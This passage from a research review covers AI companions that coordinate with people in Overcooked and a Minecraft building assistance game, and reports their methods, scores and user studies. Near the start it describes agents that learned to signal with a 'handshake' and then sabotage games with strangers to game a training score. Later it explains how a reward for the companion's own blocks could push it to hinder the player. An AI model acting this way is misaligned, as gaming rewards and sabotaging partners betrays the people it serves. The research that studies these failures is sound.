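When training uses only those two terms, the agents learn to cheat. An agent may begin by leaving a plate in a strange place, a signal that Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. A copy of the agent picks the plate up. If the partner leaves it there, the agent infers that it is playing with a stranger and plays badly for the rest of the game. This lowers the cross-play score, which training rewards, even though the two agents may cook in much the same way.

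The third term removes most of the incentive to sabotage. It covers games that begin with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switch to self-play without notice. An agent that sees its plate untouched can no longer be sure that sabotage will be rewarded. In a test game where players lose by stepping off a line, agents trained without this term stepped off in 16% of games with a stranger, while agents trained with it never did. But when the term was given too much weight, the new agent copied the first one's moves exactly in 24% of games.

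Twenty-five people tried the resulting companion in Coordination Ring. Pairs averaged 3.68 points with CoMeDi and 2.08 with a self-play agent, compared with 3.25 for people playing with an expert human. Sarkar and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 mostly followed the one of CoMeDi's eight conventions that ordinary self-play had also found, yet the self-play agent scored worst. Finding the most common convention was evidently not enough. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout, and CoMeDi probably did better partly because it coped better when people departed from the usual one.

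All of these partners were still trained to score points. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to score but tomato soup also counts. Every agent in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make onion soup. When a partner wanted tomato soup, the companion trained with that population added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

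Yu and colleagues' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some training partners private rewards, which are random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The program discards partners that behave too much alike and adds others trained to earn the ordinary points. The companion has no access to the private rewards, so it has to respond to what its partner does. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes into pots, the companion scored 278, while three older methods scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also tested it with 60 people across five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only companion that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some.

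The companion is still maximizing the game's score, and it helps with tomato soup because that earns points with this partner. Another scripted partner only put dishes on the counters. In Counter Circuit, the companion scored 79 alongside it, compared with 53 to 57 for the older methods. The companion had become better at serving soup despite the dishes, but that does not help a partner who wants dishes on the counters. In an assistance game, the companion would share the partner's private reward.

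### Training across many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran roughly the test that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They kept self-play but varied the kitchen, using a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable layouts. They left the five standard layouts out of training.

A simpler game shows why varying the layout during training might help agents work with strangers. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score only while they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and an agent from another run may have learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, a fixed rule like this stops working and the agents have to take account of each other. Agents trained on changing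 grids scored 0.931 with strangers on the original grid, which they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, agents trained across many kitchens did better on average than agents trained specifically in those kitchens. The gap was wider on 100 new layouts, where Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero every time. E3T, which mixes random moves into the training partner's play, was the leading single-kitchen method at the time. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in one kitchen learns steps such as walking to the third square from the left and interacting, rather than how to cook and deliver onions.

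Training agents in varied settings does not always stop them from forming conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game with two goals, in which both agents must stand on the same one. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained by self-play across many settings scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

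### The case against the original kitchens

If changing the kitchen helps agents work with strangers, conventions may not have been the main problem. Gessler and colleagues argue this in *OvercookedV2*, starting with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob can always work out which animal she saw from whether the number is odd or even, so the two don't need to agree on a convention. Yet self-play agents failed with new partners, because each Alice had favourite buttons and each Bob had learned only about the bulbs those buttons lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random guessed correctly every time.

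To find out how much of the trouble in the kitchens was of this kind, the researchers trained ten agents per layout by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten by self-play that started from unusual situations. To collect these, they paired the agents with one another, saved every tenth moment of the resulting games, and started later training games from a random saved moment. They repeated this ten times during training. Two different agents never trained together, so they had no chance to develop a shared convention by practice. The average scores were:

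| Layout | Ordinary: with own copy | Ordinary: with strangers | Extra situations: with own copy | Extra situations: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. The extra situations nearly eliminated the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens mainly test whether an agent can handle unfamiliar situations and are unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

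This is convincing for four of the five layouts. In Coordination Ring, where cooks have to agree on a direction, the score with strangers doubled, but a gap of 71 points out of 118 remained. The test partners were also somewhat familiar, because the saved situations came from games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play. Each agent had therefore already practised from positions its test partners tended to reach.

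Their replacement, also named OvercookedV2, gives the cooks something they need to tell each other. Each cook sees only nearby squares. The game picks a recipe at random and displays it where only one cook can see it, and the new layouts penalize wrong dishes. Randomness matters because in a game that always starts and unfolds the same way, two agents could simply memorize a sequence of moves, however little they see. The new layouts come in three kinds, each with a simple and a harder version:

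- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay a few points to press a button that reveals the recipe. Self-play agents avoid the cost by inventing a private code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether a delivery was right. Strangers have to work out a code while they play.
- In Demo Cook, the only clue to the recipe is what the informed cook does, especially which ingredients go into the pot.

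In Demo Cook, one cook has to infer the goal of the game from the other's moves. Across the six layouts, self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with copies of themselves and between −81 and 40 with strangers. Starting from extra situations raised the score with strangers from 36 to 112 in one Demo Cook kitchen, but scores with strangers were still below zero in all four kitchens of the other two kinds. Fictitious Co-Play never scored above 46 with strangers, though Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and think a larger one might do better.

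For the older methods, a good cross-play score in the original kitchens is therefore weak evidence about how companions handle conventions. Training with early copies of partners, with clashing partners or in varied kitchens may have worked largely by exposing the companion to more situations, as in the rival explanation from 2019. The studies with people are still evidence that some companions work better with people, who also create unfamiliar situations. When Gessler and colleagues tried the published 2019 agents in Cramped Room and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. A companion that avoids this is more useful, whether or not it has understood its partner's convention. The criticism applies less to the tomato kitchen, where companions failed because they misjudged what their partner was making.

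Researchers still use the five original layouts. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used all five to test a method that trains partners to avoid particular situations, so that they find different ways of doing the task. They also tested it on a game in which four agents must reach four different squares, which allows 24 equally good assignments. In that game, agents trained by self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with strangers, while agents trained with the new method scored 957 with strangers. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of the newer kitchens, the simple version of Demo Cook.

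### Programs written by language models

Gessler and colleagues expected that agents would need fundamentally new learning methods to solve the harder kitchens. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, including Gessler's coauthor Jakob Foerster, reported that better language models were enough. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, they gave general-purpose models the rules of the game, tools for writing and running code, and up to two hours to write a program that would cooperate well with independently written programs. The models could test each draft only with copies of itself, and the finished program played without further help from the language model.

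The table shows average scores with partners from separate runs. The middle column gives the best result for each kitchen among the four methods Gessler and colleagues had tested.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
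| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |

Separate runs of the same language model may not really be strangers, since they draw on the same training text and may produce the same code. To check this, Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by different models, and these pairs also beat the best earlier results. The models don't seem to have memorized the answers, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs also worked together in two kitchens designed for the study. Different companies' models may still share much background knowledge, as people do. Weaker models scored lower.

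The result contradicts the prediction about new methods but does not address the criticism of the original kitchens, because the study used only the newer ones. It also suggests that when a companion could not guess a convention, a player may be able to explain it in words instead. In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from each other, and some human groups use a written set of rules for interpreting those hints. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with a bot that follows those rules. When the model could read the rules before writing its program, the score rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

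Every partner in these tests was a program, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

### How far a simulated partner can stand in for a person

A failure in cross-play is more informative than a success. If agents trained with the same method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work well with a person. But a high score may only mean that the agents from every run learned the same habit. Jha and colleagues give the example of agents that all walk clockwise. To guard against this, they also paired agents from different methods.

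Cloned human models, another substitute for real players, imitate a few recorded games. Yu and colleagues found that the games these models produced covered only a narrow part of the range of human play. Fictitious Co-Play, a more varied version of it, and Hidden-Utility Self-Play all scored about 161 with the cloned models in Coordination Ring. With the scripted tomato cook, in a different kitchen, the same methods' scores differed by a factor of more than ten. A new method can therefore appear to be no improvement because the simulated people never do what it was designed to handle.

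Scripts and private rewards widen the range of simulated partners, and Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward can produce it. But people change how they play once they see what the companion does, as they apparently did in the 2019 study, and this can favour a rigid companion that is easy to predict. Methods can also rank differently with people than with simulated partners. In cross-play, E3T scored lower than a method that trains across many kitchens, but it scored higher when Jha and colleagues tested both with people.

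## Experiments with people in cooking games

Most researchers who test cooking companions with people use a similar design. They recruit participants at a university or through a website that pays people for small jobs, such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. After some practice, each participant plays with several companions in random order, for between 45 seconds and a few minutes each. Between games, participants rate statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way." The researchers also compare the average game scores. A session takes between fifteen minutes and an hour.

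Because everyone plays with every companion, a strong player raises all the scores instead of just one, and the random order keeps practice from favouring any one companion. A few dozen people can therefore be enough to reveal a fairly large difference between companions. But the design mostly measures how well people and companions play together when they first meet, often while the people are still learning the game.

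### New people in new kitchens

Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked. Almost all of them deal only with unfamiliar partners, not unfamiliar kitchens. Jha and colleagues had trained a companion by self-play across many kitchens, but it performed poorly when they also tried to vary its partners. Zhang and colleagues developed Cross-Environment Co-Play to vary both kitchens and partners.

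Its two training stages follow Fictitious Co-Play, except that the kitchen keeps changing in both. Six agents first train separately by self-play, and the program saves copies of each from early, middle and late in training. In the second stage, a new agent learns to cook with these frozen copies as partners.

The partners still had different habits after training in so many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, for example, some set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise. But by the researchers' measure, they were only about as varied as a Fictitious Co-Play population, and less varied than one trained with CoMeDi, which is designed to find clashing conventions. So the new method's advantage probably doesn't come from more varied partners.

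The second stage also includes a prediction task. As the companion plays, its neural network keeps a running summary of the game so far, *z*. From *z* and the companion's own action, the network has to predict the next state of the whole kitchen. Training maximizes

expected score − λ × E[ −log P(next state | *z*, own action) ]

where λ sets how much prediction matters. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the network can only predict it well if *z* contains information about the partner. Without this term, the companion scored clearly lower in cross-play.

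The researchers then recruited 73 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six companions: the new one, the cross-kitchen self-play agent, and four trained in a single kitchen (Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and two others). Across the two kitchens, the new companion scored significantly higher than each of the other five. Participants also rated it as adapting to them more, frustrating them less and getting in their way less.

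The new companion's lead is more impressive because it had never seen the test kitchens, while the four single-kitchen companions had trained in them. The researchers also tested the companions in 100 other generated kitchens that none had trained in. The single-kitchen methods failed there, and the new companion still beat the cross-kitchen self-play agent. But only AI agents played in those 100 kitchens, so the evidence that the method helps people in unfamiliar kitchens comes from two small layouts, with roughly 36 people in each.

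Zhang and colleagues tested what the companion had learned about its partners by training a simple classifier to predict from *z* whether an AI partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier became more accurate as a game went on. When they applied it to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players said they had.

The companion also acted differently with partners of different skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained AI partner, the companion usually dropped its onion in the nearer pot, apparently leaving the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it more often walked to the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. This adaptation to skill is useful, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that *z* captures broad skill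 and not the intentions of a particular partner.

### Adapting within a game, and to a second person

People have little time to get used to a partner in a game of 200 steps. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave people four minutes with each companion, in kitchens with two recipes, order deadlines and bonuses for fast delivery. Their companion, TALENTS, keeps updating its estimate of how its partner plays.

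It begins with recorded games between AI agents. A neural network compresses each stretch of play into a few numbers that help predict the player's next moves, and the program groups these summaries into playing styles. The companion then trains with simulated partners of each style, and is told which style it is facing. With a new partner, it has to work this out. It keeps a weight for each of *K* styles and updates the weights after every move:

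interim weight of style *i* ∝ old weight × P(move | style *i*)^η

new weight of style *i* = (1 − α) × interim weight + α/*K*

The first line gives more weight to styles that predicted the move well, and η sets how fast the weights change. The second gives every style a small equal share, much as the ghost-hunting dog's formula allowed for a player changing targets. In one kitchen the program found 11 styles, so with the researchers' setting of α = 0.4, no style's weight could fall below 3.6%. This meant the companion could return to a style it had nearly ruled out. When Li and colleagues swapped one simulated partner for another halfway through a game, a version without the second line failed to adjust and earned less from then on.

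In an online study, 119 people each played in one of three kitchens with TALENTS and with each of two rival agents. One rival, GAMMA, had trained with partners from a similar generative model but did not sort them into styles. The other had trained directly with a population of agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either rival. People also rated TALENTS higher for trust and team fluency, but these differences were significant only against the simpler rival.

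The swap test used only simulated partners. The experiment with people compared whole systems, so it doesn't show whether TALENTS did better because it revised its estimate of the player's strategy during the game or because it had trained with better partners.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) added a second person to the team, so the companion has to fit in with whatever the two people work out between themselves. The method first trains teams of agents with a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. It then rewards the companion when its team's play comes to resemble that of the best training teams.

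Thirty people took part, ten alone with the AI and twenty in two-person teams. Each played in three kitchens with the new companion and two rivals. They could not talk, and the game waited for everyone to choose a move, so the AI gained nothing from being fast. For each team size, the new companion had a significant advantage in just one kitchen:

| Team | Kitchen | New companion | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
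| One person and AI | Pipeline | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people and AI | Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

(MEP trains a companion with a population of agents that it rewards for behaving differently from one another.)

Sheng and Paleja expected the method to help most in Pipeline, where the cooks have to complete a long chain of steps before they earn anything. It did when the AI played with one person, but with two people the advantage was not statistically significant. With only ten teams in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement, so the other results are little evidence for or against the method. The experiment still provides some of the only evidence on how such a companion works with more than one person.

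In the three-player games, people trusted the AI companions less than they trusted their human teammate. Sheng and Paleja warn that a companion that steers a team could disrupt coordination between the people or encourage efficient habits that not everyone wants.

### Twenty rounds with the same partner

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, present software for running experiments like these. To demonstrate it, they had each person play 20 short rounds of Cramped Room with the same partner. After exclusions, they had data from 23 people who played with an agent trained by self-play and from 18 pairs of people.

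The human pairs improved steadily. People who played with the agent did not score significantly more as the rounds went on, but they delivered a growing share of the soups themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, so its skill hid the people's learning.

This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the agent delivered an average of 7.5 soups per round, far more than a person and the agent did together, so the mixed pairs had plenty of room to improve. People may have learned to take over the job they liked best without learning to help the agent work faster. The study also paid a bonus of three cents per dish delivered, which may have made delivering seem like the most important job.

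The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and they recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even so, the division of work changed while the score stayed steady, and an experiment with one game per companion would not have shown that change.

### Whether people want the partner that scores best

People often prefer the companion they score best with. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 59 people play pairs of 45-second rounds, one with a self-play agent and one with a companion trained by Behavior Shaping. After each pair, people said which partner they preferred. They scored significantly higher with the Behavior Shaping companion in four of the five standard kitchens, and most people preferred it in those four. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it had neither advantage.

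The best-known counterexample comes from Hanabi. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared a partner that followed hand-written rules with one trained by reinforcement learning to play with strangers. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally had a negative view of the learned one. This shows that people can get similar scores with two partners and still find them very different to play with. The learned agent is now old, so the result doesn't show that people dislike learned partners in general.

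McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment looked at one possible reason, how much say the player has. Behavior Shaping supplements the game's own reward with personal rewards for delivering a dish, putting an onion in a pot and putting soup on a plate. The weights on these rewards change from game to game during training, and the companion can see them. After training, a person can change the companion's behavior by setting the weights. Hidden-Utility Self-Play also used private rewards, but to create varied training partners.

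The researchers recruited 116 people and assigned each to two kitchens. In each kitchen, a participant played three rounds with a companion whose settings they chose, three with one whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings were hidden. The settings could encourage, discourage or stay neutral about two jobs, delivering dishes (which included plating) and putting onions in pots. For a tenth round, participants picked one of the three companions.

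The table shows the estimated effects on ratings, which used a 21-point scale. The first two rows compare each partner with the partner whose settings were hidden, at the same score.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Player chooses the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

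Being able to choose the settings added slightly more enjoyment than delivering another dish. Seeing the settings made the companion more predictable but not noticeably more enjoyable, so people seem to have valued the control itself and not just the information. They also rated the companion they controlled as more effective when the score was the same, which is a good reason not to use such ratings to measure performance. People rated a companion lower if they thought it had ignored its settings, especially if they had chosen those settings themselves.

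People were most likely to pick the controllable companion for the final round. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some performance for a partner they can predict. But players had used the controls for only three rounds in each kitchen, and many probably didn't know which settings scored best.

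Researchers can also make a companion easier to predict without changing it. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate program on recordings of a companion's games to predict its next three moves, which the game displayed as a trail of arrows and icons. The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, which saw these predictions, random ones or none. Everyone played 80-second games in five kitchens, with a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

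The trained predictions raised scores in four of the five kitchens, with both agents. Random predictions did not help, so the benefit came from the information rather than the novelty of the display. In the fifth kitchen, most pairs quickly settled on having one player fill the pots while the other served. Their routes hardly crossed, so there was little for the predictions to improve.

The program predicted between 60% and 87% of moves correctly in games with people, depending on the kitchen and the agent. This was enough for people to feel better able to tell what their partner was about to do. They also scored more with the partner but were no more satisfied with it, perhaps partly because each person saw only one kind of display and had nothing to compare it with.

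Ratings therefore seem to follow the score when two companions differ mainly in how well they play. They don't follow it when people gain control but the score stays the same, or when the higher score comes from something other than the companion, such as a better display.

### Who takes part and who chooses the rivals

Li and colleagues recruited 119 people, but their statistical tests imply that about 86 remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of ratings. They removed games by inactive participants and questionnaires from people who failed attention checks. Removing careless answers is sensible, but removing inactive players could bias the results in the companion's favor, because some may have stopped moving when it left them nothing useful to do.

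Experimenters also have to change the game to make it fair. An AI agent can act at every time step, which in the TALENTS kitchens meant ten times a second, while people manage three or four actions a second. Li and colleagues slowed their agents down to match. Sheng and Paleja's game waited for every player, which removed the time pressure, so a companion that works well there might still get in the way in a real-time game.

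In each comparison of training methods, the researchers who invented the new method also chose which methods to compare it with. Leaving out a strong rival can make any method look like the best. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T in their test with people, although it had scored higher with people than the cross-kitchen self-play agent in the experiment by Jha and colleagues. Sheng and Paleja left out TALENTS, although they acknowledged that it outperforms both of the rivals they used. They had a fair reason, because TALENTS chooses from hand-designed high-level actions, which give it extra knowledge of the task. But because of these omissions, none of the experiments tests all three of the newest companions with the same group of people, so nobody can say which is the best partner.

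Most participants don't know the game's designers or the companion, and they are paid to play. In several studies, they also earned a bonus for a higher score or for each dish. The bonus gave them a good reason to make soup and little reason to do anything else, such as explore the kitchen or do the job they enjoy. If people still wanted control under those conditions, players who choose a game for fun may well want more of it.

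## Experiments in Minecraft: helping to build an unknown house

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft Building Assistance Game, the companion must infer the goal from what the player does, whereas a cooking companion is given the goal of making soup. The player sees a house as a transparent blueprint over the game world and tries to build it. The companion sees every block and every move but not the blueprint, and the two cannot talk. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

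### The rules of the game

The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block means choosing both a cell and a type, so there are over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment because players have limited reach.

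Both players have unlimited blocks. The researchers also built a version in which players have to collect materials, but they chose unlimited blocks because that makes helping harder. If players had to collect materials, the companion could help by fetching them, whatever the player was building.

The houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled many of them down to fit the grid and kept separate sets for training and testing, so they always tested the companion on houses it had never seen. Guessing the goal is easier than it sounds with 10^400 possibilities, because most of those arrangements of blocks look nothing like a house, while real houses tend to have floors, walls with level tops, and roofs.

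Let d(s) be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state *s* into the finished house. If the players' moves lead to state s′, the reward is

R = d(s) − d(s′)

This is where the +1 for a correct block and the −1 for a wrong one come from. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but the text makes the intention clear.)

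### Why standard reinforcement learning built almost nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it did not help as a companion that could not see it. The "player" in these tests was a model of a human trained by behaviour cloning. Alone, it completed 70.8% of the house with 200 place and break actions. With the PPO companion, it completed 71.6% with 203 actions, and the companion's own net contribution was zero.

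A wrong block loses as many points as a right one gains, so building is worthwhile only when the companion is right more than half the time. An untrained companion is nearly always wrong, so it soon learns to stop building and then gets no feedback on which blocks would have been right. The reward is also very noisy. It includes points for the player's blocks, which the companion can influence only indirectly, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggles because it has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from this one signal.

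The experiments tested 21 variants of PPO. The best one built 7.2% of the house and saved the player nine actions. It had an extra training term that encouraged the right block types, and it earned rewards only for its own blocks. When the reward also included the player's blocks, PPO companions tended to wander, do nothing, or place and break the same block over and over.

The researchers warn that rewarding only the companion's own blocks could be dangerous. The companion gains nothing when the player places a correct block and loses the chance to place that block itself, so it has an incentive to keep the player from building. The researchers do not report that any companion did this, but rewarding PPO this way, which made it slightly useful, also meant that the companion and the player no longer shared a reward.

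### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires the next state and the reward for each move. In the building game, the next state also depends on the player's actions, and the reward depends on the hidden house, so AssistanceZero has to predict both.

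Its neural network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the companion could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The player head gives a probability for each action the player might take next.

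The distance *d* is a sum over cells, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that one cell. The goal head can therefore output 11,000 numbers (1,100 cells times ten block types) instead of a probability for every possible house. If it gives stone a probability of 80% in some cell, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average.

Before each move, the program runs a series of simulated continuations of the game. Each one goes as follows:

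1. Starting from the current history *h*, the program picks the companion action *a* with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the action's average result in earlier simulations, π is the policy head's probability for it, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and N(h, a) is how many of them chose *a*. The formula favours actions that have worked well, along with promising ones that the program has rarely tried.
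2. It draws a player action at random, using the player head's probabilities.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward using the goal head's probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not examined before. The network then makes new predictions for that history and estimates its value.
5. It uses the result to update Q for every action along the way.

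The companion then favours the actions that the search chose most often. The network predicts the house again after every simulated move, so the search can account for what the player's next move might reveal. When the rectangle on the ground could still become several things, waiting may score higher than digging, even without a hand-written rule for when to wait.

AssistanceZero trains by playing many games with a human model. After each batch of games, it adjusts the network to reduce the average of this quantity over the recorded steps:

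KL(search's choices ‖ policy head)
+ 0.01 × (value head − reward collected afterwards)²
− 3 × log P(true house | history)
+ w × KL(new house prediction ‖ earlier house prediction)
− log P(player's actual move | history)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of the gap between two distributions that is also used in the theory of assistance. The first line trains the policy head to imitate the search, so that the next search starts from better suggestions. The second makes the value estimates more accurate. The third penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the real house, and the fifth for giving a low probability to the player's real move. The program can calculate the third because it has the blueprint during training, even though the companion doesn't see the blueprint during play.

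The fourth line discourages the network from changing its earlier predictions too much. The researchers added it because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. They raised *w* from 0 to 30 during training. In a smaller test, the companion built 18% of the house without this term and 25% with it, although the margins of error overlapped. Removing the network's memory had a much clearer effect, as the companion contributed nothing without it.

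In the main test, over 1,000 games, AssistanceZero did far better than PPO:

| Companion | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The companion built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions by about a fifth. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search during the test and used only the policy head. The search had already improved the policy head during training, so AssistanceZero did not beat PPO simply by spending more computation on each move.

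### Which human model to train with

The player in that table is a program, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players to see which imitated people best and produced the best companion. They collected data from 18 games in which five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, built houses. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

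Two of the models came from reinforcement learning and simply maximized reward. Three used behaviour cloning, trained on the solo games, the assisted games or both. The other three added a search to each of the cloned models, a method called piKL. The table compares the reward-maximizing models with the cloned and piKL models that used all 18 games:

| Builder | Prediction error | House built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
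|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log P(the move the person made), measured on people building alone. Assuming natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means the model typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the person's actual move. AlphaZero typically assigned it about 0.1%.

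The reward-maximizing models build much faster than people and predict people's moves very badly. This is a problem for the theory of assistance, much of which assumes the kind of noisily rational player that the PPO model approximates. That assumption seems to fit people poorly when there are thousands of possible moves and many sensible orders in which to build a house.

The cloned model predicted single moves best but built more slowly than people did, completing 71% of the house in 20 minutes compared with their 95%. A small error takes the model into a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another error, and these errors add up over a long game.

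The piKL model starts from the cloned model's probabilities and searches for moves that earn reward while staying close to them. One setting controls how close it stays. With a looser setting, the model built 39% of the house in three minutes, and with a tighter one it built 21%. The researchers chose the setting in between, which gave 26%, partly because it matched people's speed, so the close match in the table is partly a result of tuning.

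A separate test supports the choice better. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a companion with each of the eight models, then paired every companion with every model. Companions trained with piKL models did best overall, measured by how much of the house the pair finished and how few actions the player needed. Those trained with reward-maximizing models did worst. This suggests that the piKL companions had not just adapted to the quirks of one simulated player, though it doesn't prove that they suit real people.

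### Companions that learn by imitation

To test whether a simpler method would have worked as well, the researchers also trained two companions in ways that resemble the training of commercial AI assistants.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare one companion to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They had the cloned human model play 10,000 games, removed the blueprint from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next move. In the game, the companion makes the predicted move itself when the prediction is confident enough, and otherwise does nothing. They made the other companion by training this network further to copy the expert human helper in the recorded games, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

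With the piKL model as the player, neither helped much:

| Companion | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned companion, but it had only nine games of expert help to learn from, far fewer examples than commercial assistants are trained on. AssistanceZero got much more out of the same recordings because it used them to build a simulated player and then trained with that player for as long as needed. Fine-tuning on thousands of recorded games might close some of the gap between the two companions. AssistanceZero also had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same piKL model that played the person.

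The experiments did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in which people compare an AI system's outputs and the system learns to produce the ones they prefer. More than half of a companion's actions are usually movement, and people can't easily judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

### The study with sixteen people

In the test with real players, Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of 16 people a different house. Each person built their house once alone for practice, then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned companion, and with an experienced human player. Like the AI companions, the human helper could not see the blueprint.

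People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the researchers varied the order of the conditions with a Latin square, which spreads each condition evenly over early and late positions. Participants did not know which helper they had or whether the three helpers differed.

Participants rated each helper from 1 to 5. The human expert averaged 4.0 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the fine-tuned companion 1.7, with 90% confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5 points. Some participants said the fine-tuned companion was no help at all.

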